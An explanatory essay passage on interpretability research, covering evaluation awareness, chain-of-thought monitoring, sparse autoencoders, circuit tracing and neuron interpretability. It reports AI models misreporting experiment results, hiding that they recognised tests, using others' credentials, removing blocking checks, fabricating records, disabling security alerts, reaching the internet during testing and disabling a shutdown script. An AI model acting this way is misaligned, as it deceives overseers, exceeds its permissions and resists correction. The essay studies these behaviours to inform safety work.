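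Interpretability researchers can answer that they don't need to explain the whole model. Amodei's comparison with MRI supports this, since a scan can show a doctor a tumour without explaining how the brain thinks. Evidence also suggests that some behaviours have short explanations. OpenAI's circuit for closing quotation marks has only a few connections, and Arora and colleagues found that small groups of neurons carried the steps in questions like the one about Dallas.

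I find this persuasive for narrow questions, and it's enough to reject the claim that interpretability is hopeless.

Scanning a model's internals helps less with general capabilities. The ability to handle almost any task is spread widely through the model, so scans that each answer one question may never combine into an explanation of it.

### AI systems as experimenters

If improving AI takes only trial and error and enough computation, AI systems should be able to do it themselves, because they can propose changes and run experiments without a break. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a 2026 test of this by Epoch AI, which asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a fine-tuning method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 3,000 specialised chips for an hour. The researchers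 compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen the SDPO paper.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After the researchers adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains made outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%, and the remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

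Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs, which produces a higher best score by luck alone. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of *s*, the best of five will on average be about 1.16*s* above the mean, even if the method doesn't help. Transcripts show that both models recognised this and did it anyway. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

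Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly copying SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

The study counts against the simplest version of the view, in which computation and a score are enough. The agents had both, and they wasted much of the computation on noise. However, the study covers a single task with a small budget, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been very fast. Pachocki writes that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models.

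Agents do much better when they can check their own success. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that an AI method called TTT-Discover sped up code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, by more than 15% over the best human versions. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes narrow tasks with verifiable results from research in which somebody has to decide what counts as a good result.

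The failed attempts are weak evidence that a lack of interpretability was the problem, because SDPO succeeded with models that nobody could fully explain either.

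## The view that opacity limits control more than capability

Opacity may limit developers' control over their models more than it limits the models' capabilities. Control means choosing how a model behaves and predicting what it will do in new situations. On this view, developers can keep raising a model's abilities with computation, data and trial and error, but they can't predict what else a round of training will change, and testing afterwards won't reveal everything. The developer in Goodfire's example lacked control because she wanted to improve the model's maths, but training also made it talk like a pirate.

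The best-known case for something like this view is Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He takes rising capability for granted, calling progress "inexorable", but argues that people can still steer the technology. Most of the problems he attributes to opacity concern steering. Developers can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that nobody intended, so they struggle to rule it out. They can't block every trick that gets a model to reveal dangerous information, because they learn of each trick only when somebody finds it. Behavioural testing is especially weak against deception. Amodei compares it to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, since a deceptive model would give the same reassuring answer as an honest one.

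The essay says Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but Amodei forecast that a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI would take 5 to 10 years, arriving between 2030 and 2035. He said he would bet strongly on that forecast. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts were right, developers would have extremely capable systems for years before they could diagnose them reliably.

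His optimism rested partly on an exercise at Anthropic. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong with it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But these teams knew the model had a flaw, whereas a developer checking a new model does not know whether it has one.

Amodei also wants developers to keep these tools mostly out of training. If they train a model until its scan looks clean, they can't tell whether they have removed the problem or only the sign of it. He therefore recommends treating a scan like a hidden exam, which loses its value once the student has practised on the questions. This advice is in tension with Goodfire's plan to shape training through a model's features.

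### What tests of behaviour miss

In a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI accepts that it can't place a model in every possible environment and has to rely on a limited set. Such tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 100,000. A developer who runs 10,000 test tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, because 0.99999^10,000 is about 0.905. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will do the harmful thing about ten times a day.

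Running more tests would solve this problem if models behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere, but some recognise tests. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour at all in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by altering its activations. They recorded the activations *h* for two prompts, one telling the model that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user, and took the difference:

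*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(real)

They then subtracted this pattern from the model's activations during the alignment tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. By ordinary statistics, 1,000 clean tests would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.3%. That calculation assumes the model treats a test like any other task, and here it did not.

The 8% figure is uncertain because changing a model's activations can cause strange behaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers call separating these side effects from the intended effect a core difficulty of such work. The subtraction also removed only part of the model's awareness of tests. Still, the original score of 0% was clearly misleading.

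Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI studied models that often reason about the test itself, which it calls metagaming, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is partly because of what a model thinks the test measures. For example, a model might ignore a warning if it reasons that the test is checking whether it can finish the job. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they overstated how often models ignore warnings.

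OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having different models continue from the same point. If the conversation involves an agent using software tools, a separate language model imitates the tools' responses. These imitations can contain inconsistencies, which more capable models are better at spotting, so later models may recognize a test as artificial even if earlier ones treated it as real.

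Monitoring models during real work avoids the artificial setting of a test. In one internal case, a user told an OpenAI agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it applied the instruction to monitoring notifications. A test designer might never have thought of that combination. But monitors miss some misbehaviour, and rare failures can take a long time to appear.

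OpenAI therefore also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. The agents change a task, watch how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. But like other tests, these searches can't rule out a failure.

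### When models stop writing out their reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which developers can examine as well as the final answer. Google DeepMind's researchers used these steps to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being switched off. They gave the model a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and it sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

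The model's written reasoning pointed to a conflict between the instruction to finish the problems and the instruction to allow the shutdown, though its behavior could easily pass for self-preservation. The researchers tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then complied every time. They had planned to use more elaborate tools if necessary, but they didn't need to look inside the model.

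This method works only if the reasoning that matters appears in the text, and the newest models write down less of it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (September 2026), OpenAI explained that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and said it did not intend this. OpenAI's Pachocki told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder.

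Unwritten reasoning can also hide that a model has recognised a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the translations indicated that the model sometimes identified a test without mentioning it. The translations can be wrong, but the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. Somebody reading only the model's words would have taken its good behaviour in those cases at face value.

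Both companies found a decline from one model to the next, so developers may still catch a great deal by reading a model's written reasoning. But the findings support the view that control can decrease as capability increases. A model that can solve harder problems without writing anything down is more capable, but it leaves developers with less evidence of how it reached its answers.

### Two laboratories settle for partial understanding

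Anthropic's interpretability team says it is changing its plans partly because models are becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year the team has turned towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as watching activations for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research into how models generalise from their training.

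The other main reason is how models behaved in 2026. *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, in Tahiti Infos, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed since July that models took unplanned or forbidden actions during testing. Some of these models reached the internet and intruded on outside sites, so far without significant consequences. Lindsey says investigations of such cases often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

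Anthropic is therefore unlikely to meet its 2027 target. Lindsey reports that the company now monitors its products with systems built on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It is too early to judge Amodei's longer-term forecast. His comparison with MRI fits the new plan better than the old one.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. They were disappointed by how little progress they and others had made towards reverse-engineering whole networks. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as long chains of thought and agents working in complicated environments. They wanted results within about ten years and particularly valued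 work that would be useful within two to five, in case very advanced AI arrived that soon.

Their experience with sparse autoencoders shaped the decision. For the first half of 2024 they worked on improving a score for how accurately the features could rebuild a model's activations, but nobody knew how good the score had to be. They learned more from trying practical tasks. They had expected detectors built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted, simpler methods worked better. The team now ties its projects to tasks with measurable results, and tries to check within two weeks whether an exploratory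 idea is making progress.

Some readers of the announcement objected that this would steer people away from fundamental discoveries. One commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone within ten years. The team concedes that this might be true and that its own members disagree about how much open-ended research to do, but it expects researchers to do plenty of it anyway because they enjoy it. Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Goodfire is much more hopeful. In October 2026 one of its researchers said that people could already understand most neurons in large models, a claim that Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers important but partly overstated.

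Both teams work on safety, so their reasons for changing course are weak evidence about whether deeper understanding would also make models more capable, but they are relevant to how much understanding control requires. Anthropic's researchers were far from fully explaining Sonnet 4.5, yet they needed only a pair of prompts to show that a test result was wrong. Developers may be able to regain a good deal of control this way, provided they already suspect what the problem is.

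### Whether control and capability can be separated

One objection to this view is that control failures may also be capability failures. An accountant who sometimes invents records is not a capable accountant, and the same could be true of an AI agent. Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, it will complete a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time.

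Amodei's essay supports the objection. He writes that companies don't use AI in many financial and safety-critical settings because they can't fully limit its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. The law also requires an explanation of each decision for some uses, such as assessing mortgage applications, so opacity is a legal obstacle even when the model is accurate.

Poor control also takes time and staff away from building models. OpenAI took a capable internal model offline while it built new safeguards, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (July 2026). The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic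 pushes next AI model to January*.

The objection is right about usefulness, but it treats two kinds of failure as one. An agent that loses track of a long job fails to finish it. Tests of whether the job was finished will catch this, so developers can reduce such failures by trial and error. An agent that uses somebody else's password may finish the job perfectly. It has the ability its developers wanted but uses it in a way they didn't intend. A test that checks only the result will pass it, and reinforcement learning based on that test will make the behaviour more likely.

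The delays so far also look small beside the pace of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen 14 points a year, so six weeks amount to about 1.6 points, and one company's pause doesn't stop its competitors. Another of Anthropic's measures could have a more serious effect. Mathur reports that the company now assesses how easily it can monitor the results of a major new algorithm before using it in training. If a method would make Anthropic's models more capable but the company rejects it because nobody could monitor the result, opacity will have held back capability.

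## How much of a model's inner working can be read today

A company that avoids training methods it can't monitor needs to know how well its researchers can read a model. For several years, most researchers saw neurons as the main obstacle, because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. They built tools to look beyond individual neurons, including the sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind later gave lower priority. In October 2026, one of the people who first described these mixed responses concluded that he and his colleagues had misinterpreted them. Knowing why a network might mix concepts helps in judging whether he is right.

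### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a model has two neurons with which to keep track of three concepts: rain, chess and Portugal. Two activations mark a point on a flat sheet of paper, so the model can give each concept its own direction on the sheet. The three directions are as far apart as possible when they are 120° apart:

rain = (1, 0)

chess = (−0.5, 0.87)

Portugal = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text is only about rain, the activations are 1 and 0. A later part of the model can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the activations by that concept's two numbers and adding the products. This gives 1 for rain, −0.5 for chess and −0.5 for Portugal. The two negative readings are interference, the effect of one concept on the readings of the others. They are harmless here because a neuron that replaces negative totals with zero removes them.

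Interference matters when concepts appear together. Rain and chess at full strength add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each then reads 0.5 instead of 1. If rain is at full strength but chess is only at 0.4, chess reads −0.1 and seems to be absent. With all three concepts at full strength, the activations cancel to (0, 0), as if the text mentioned none of them.

Such collisions are rare if the concepts are rare. If each one appears in 1% of tokens, independently of the others, about 3% of tokens involve at least one of them, but only 0.03% involve two or more. The network has therefore stored a third concept while making errors in only about 1% of the cases where any of the three appears. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on invented data and found that this arrangement emerges from training on its own. When many features were active at once,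 the networks stored the most important ones in directions that didn't overlap and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

Both neurons in the example are polysemantic. The first goes up for rain and down for chess and Portugal, and the second goes up for chess and down for Portugal, so a researcher studying either one alone would find a mix of unrelated topics.

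However, polysemantic neurons don't necessarily indicate superposition. Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one proposed explanation for them, a distinction drawn in the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. For example, a model could store two concepts in two neurons, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both.

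### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

If networks do overlap their concepts, anyone who wants a list of the concepts has to work out the directions from the activations. Researchers record a model's activations on a great deal of text and train a sparse autoencoder on them. For each list of activations *x*, the autoencoder first calculates the strengths *f* of the features in a dictionary, which is usually far longer than *x*:

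*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions *d*, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant *c*:

*x*′ = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions so as to reduce the loss:

loss = |*x* − *x*′|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. Every direction has length 1, so the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller strengths.

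The penalty on total feature strength leads training to find meaningful directions. For example, a text about chess might give two neurons the activations (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains the chess direction can rebuild them with one feature at strength 1. A dictionary that contains only the neurons' own axes, pointing both ways, needs one feature at 0.5 and another at 0.87, for a total of 1.37. Both rebuild the activations, but the first has the lower total, so training favours it. Each feature then needs a label, and researchers now mostly have another language model read the passages where the feature is strongest and write one.

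The same penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of every feature it finds. With λ = 0.1, the loss for the chess text is lowest when the feature's strength is 0.95, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error. Newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Autoencoders also miss larger parts of a model's inner workings. In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's real activations, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. By the scaling laws described earlier, that is a large loss, and researchers have no labels for the missing part. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs, but Anthropic's largest autoencoder for it, with 34 million features, had features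 for only about 60% of them.

Labels can also mislead. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) found features that seemed to detect words beginning with a certain letter but skipped some of those words for no apparent reason. This happens because training penalizes the dictionary for activating features. If the dictionary already has a feature for the word "short", it can reduce the penalty by letting that feature carry the information that the word begins with "s" and leaving the "s" feature at zero. A developer who relied on the "s" feature would run into exceptions that its label doesn't mention. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a looser example of a feature that researchers labelled "God" but that might be active in any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

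Autoencoders also don't converge on a single dictionary of features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that about 30% of the features were shared. The rest may still be useful descriptions, but they are hard to see as the model's own list of concepts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list high reconstruction error among the method's shortcomings and note that the method breaks down a network's activations, not the mechanisms that produce them.

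### The dead salmon

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" spots in its brain. The analysis tests thousands of small volumes separately, so if random noise crosses the threshold for activity once in 1,000 tests, a scan of 8,000 volumes will show about eight active ones even when there is no brain activity. The salmon's active spots disappeared after standard corrections for the number of tests.

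Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that AI interpretability has the same problem. They note that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the clearest case, Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and an automatic rating system judged the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models.

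Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a feature can respond only to "Portugal" without the network having learned anything about Portugal. A readable label may therefore describe the input text and not anything the model does with it. This finding doesn't show that the features of trained models are false, but interpretable-looking features are not enough to show what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with a random network. Méloux and colleagues go further and want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against rival explanations.

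### Tracing a single answer

Changing a feature and watching the output is a stronger test than labelling it, and circuit tracing builds on this. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. The transcoder's features can therefore stand in for the neurons, and Anthropic's researchers used about 30 million of these features.

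In a smaller research model, the replacement produced the same next token as the original only about half the time. So for each prompt the researchers add a correction that makes up the difference, and hold the pattern of attention fixed. They can then calculate a feature's contribution to another by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection between them. If a feature for Texas has strength 2 and its connection to a feature that promotes "Austin" has weight 0.3, it contributes 0.6. The researchers draw the contributions as a graph, remove the weak ones, and group features that do similar jobs. Finally, they change the features in the original model to see whether the answer changes as expected from the graph.

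When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows a path through Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also has a weaker direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". A developer can therefore see that this model both reasons through the state and takes a shortcut.

Anthropic's researchers also traced how the model plans a rhyme and adds two numbers, but they say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even their successes, they say, capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose which prompts to study, and most were short, so the share could be lower for the long documents and tasks people use these models for. The method also takes the attention pattern as given, so it can't explain why the model attended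 to one word and ignored another. Some answers may depend mainly on which words the model attends to.

### Turning activations into sentences

Reading a graph of features takes training and patience. A natural language autoencoder produces ordinary sentences instead. Anthropic used one to find signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test but not said so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the method as a sparse autoencoder with English in place of the feature dictionary.

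The method uses two altered copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a description of the activation. The second, the reconstructor, consists of the model's early layers up to the one under study, and uses the description to reconstruct the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the pair by the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *h*′. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser's better-scored descriptions more likely, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor.

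At first an unaltered copy writes nonsense, since it has never met an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting language. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |*h* − *h*′|²) / (average of |*h* − *m*|²)

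Here *m* is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always output the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone score 0.3 to 0.4, and training raises the score to 0.6–0.8.

A good score doesn't prove that the descriptions are true, so the researchers tested them in other ways. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. "Rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the altered lines were odd.

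In another case, the descriptions helped researchers find a fault in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to a user whose first language was really Russian, which led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. Nothing in the model's replies pointed to the cause, so the search might have taken a long time without the descriptions.

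Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports signs that a model recognised it was being tested without saying so in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding actions and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% in real conversations with users. Nobody can directly check what a model has recognised, but this pattern is what one would expect if the method worked. Making a test more realistic also lowered the figure.

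The company also tested whether an AI investigator could find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. The investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The autoencoders helped a lot, but the investigator still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

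The descriptions often contain fabricated claims. One attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims are usually right about the theme and wrong about the details, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more often true. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and look for independent evidence. Reading every description is also impractical, because at 300 tokens each, a transcript of 10,000 tokens would require 3 million tokens of explanation for a single layer.

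Other researchers soon asked whether the round trip measures the right thing. A description could identify an activation without explaining what it represents, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, were better at classifying what kind of activation it was.

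False descriptions can even raise the score. If the verbaliser always wrote "a king of Spain" for activations about chess, the reconstructor could learn the convention and reconstruct those activations very well. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that verbaliser-reconstructor pairs consistently developed such private codes when trained in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the correct descriptions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), longer training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

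The trouble arises partly because the score rewards only the best single guess. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 or 2 with equal chance otherwise. For both, the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so they get the same score despite meaning different things. The same paper proposes scoring a description by the whole range of activations it fits. In tests on three families of open models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of invented detail.

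There is also evidence that the descriptions contain information a reader of the text would miss. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers asked the open model Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. They gave it either the text or descriptions of four to eight activations it produced while processing that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all 32 wordings of the question. So the method can reveal information in the model's activations that the model can't report when asked, though any given sentence of a description may be wrong.

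### The dispute over clean neurons

All these tools rest on the assumption that neurons are poor units for analyzing a model. Arora and colleagues had already weakened that assumption by finding that circuits built from neurons were as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped write the 2020 paper that spread the idea of superposition, rejects it outright in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

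Cammarata's argument begins with the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars in an image model called InceptionV1. He now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata proposes that such neurons grow by what he calls recursive generalisation. For example, a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated.

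Recursive generalisation and superposition make different predictions about a network that runs short of neurons. Superposition predicts that the network will pack unrelated things together, while recursive generalisation predicts that its neurons will become broader, so that one car neuron covers many kinds of car. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons broaden in this way. He also says that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret, whereas almost none were in the original. This is the best-supported part of his case, but it concerns image models.

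For language models, he relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in current models can have negative as well as positive activations, and the two signs can have different functions, so he counts each sign of a neuron separately, as a "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results in models with trillions of weights.

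Cammarata himself warns against relying on the 90% figure, which depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which some people would call one topic and others several. The figure is also hard to compare with earlier work. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, and he now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500. But the older project tested how well a written explanation let another model predict a neuron's activations, which is a harder test than having one main meaning. Mowshowitz likewise objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't comparable.

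Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) then studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and the other groups stay idle. When the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

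They call this effect modest, but a small rise in loss can matter a good deal. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 70 billion weights whose loss rose by 2.9% would predict text about as well as one with 15 billion weights trained on the same data. The comparison is rough because Qwen's model has a different design. Still, the neurons the researchers set to zero clearly contribute to the model's predictions.

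AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron by experimenting on it, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with values simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage, at least where the neuron was strongly active. The agents could also write passages that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text.

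These are much better tests than asking whether a label sounds sensible. But the 95% is less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, it will pick out about 51 of every 1,000 passages, only one of them correctly. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic. For instance, a neuron that mostly handles Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

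Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. The researchers estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

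Their estimate is compatible with neurons that fire in unrelated situations, because it concerns one contribution at a time. It also depends on the J-lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy data corrupts the original lens, and they have since improved it.

The sharpest challenge to the numbers came from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026). The group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights and measured how many neurons each had to keep for each token so that its loss rose by no more than 2.9%. Within each family of "dense" models, in which every neuron is available for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smaller model to 21.5%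 in the larger one. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high.

| Family | Sizes compared (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
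| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading the labels of 286,000 neurons at one per second would take about 79 hours, and that would cover a single token.

The group also questions the figure of 320 neurons. Tigges and colleagues left alone one expert that is active on every token. If that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, though ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens together. The group has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used. Its results do not contradict the claim that most neurons have one main function, since a model could use a huge number of neurons that are each easy to label.

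Google DeepMind's Nanda objects on different grounds. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, he said a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

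The example is contrived, but its numbers are realistic. If 286,000 neurons matter for one token, they form about 41 billion pairs. A complete list of labels has one entry for each neuron, so it doesn't describe what any pair does together.

### Labels, explanations and predictions

Cammarata and Nanda may disagree less about the neurons than about what to conclude from them. Labelling a model's parts means accurately describing what each part responds to and contributes. Explaining an answer means showing which parts produced it for a particular prompt, and how. Predicting behaviour means saying what the model will do with an untried input. Researchers can label a model's parts well and still predict its behaviour badly.

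Labels might show that the earlier model, which learns to pick the larger of two numbers, has one neuron for the first digit and another for the number of digits. From the labels alone, the developer couldn't tell which neuron determines the answer for (9, 12), or whether she had built a general ability. To find out, she would have to see how the neurons work together, including on pairs unlike those she has already examined.

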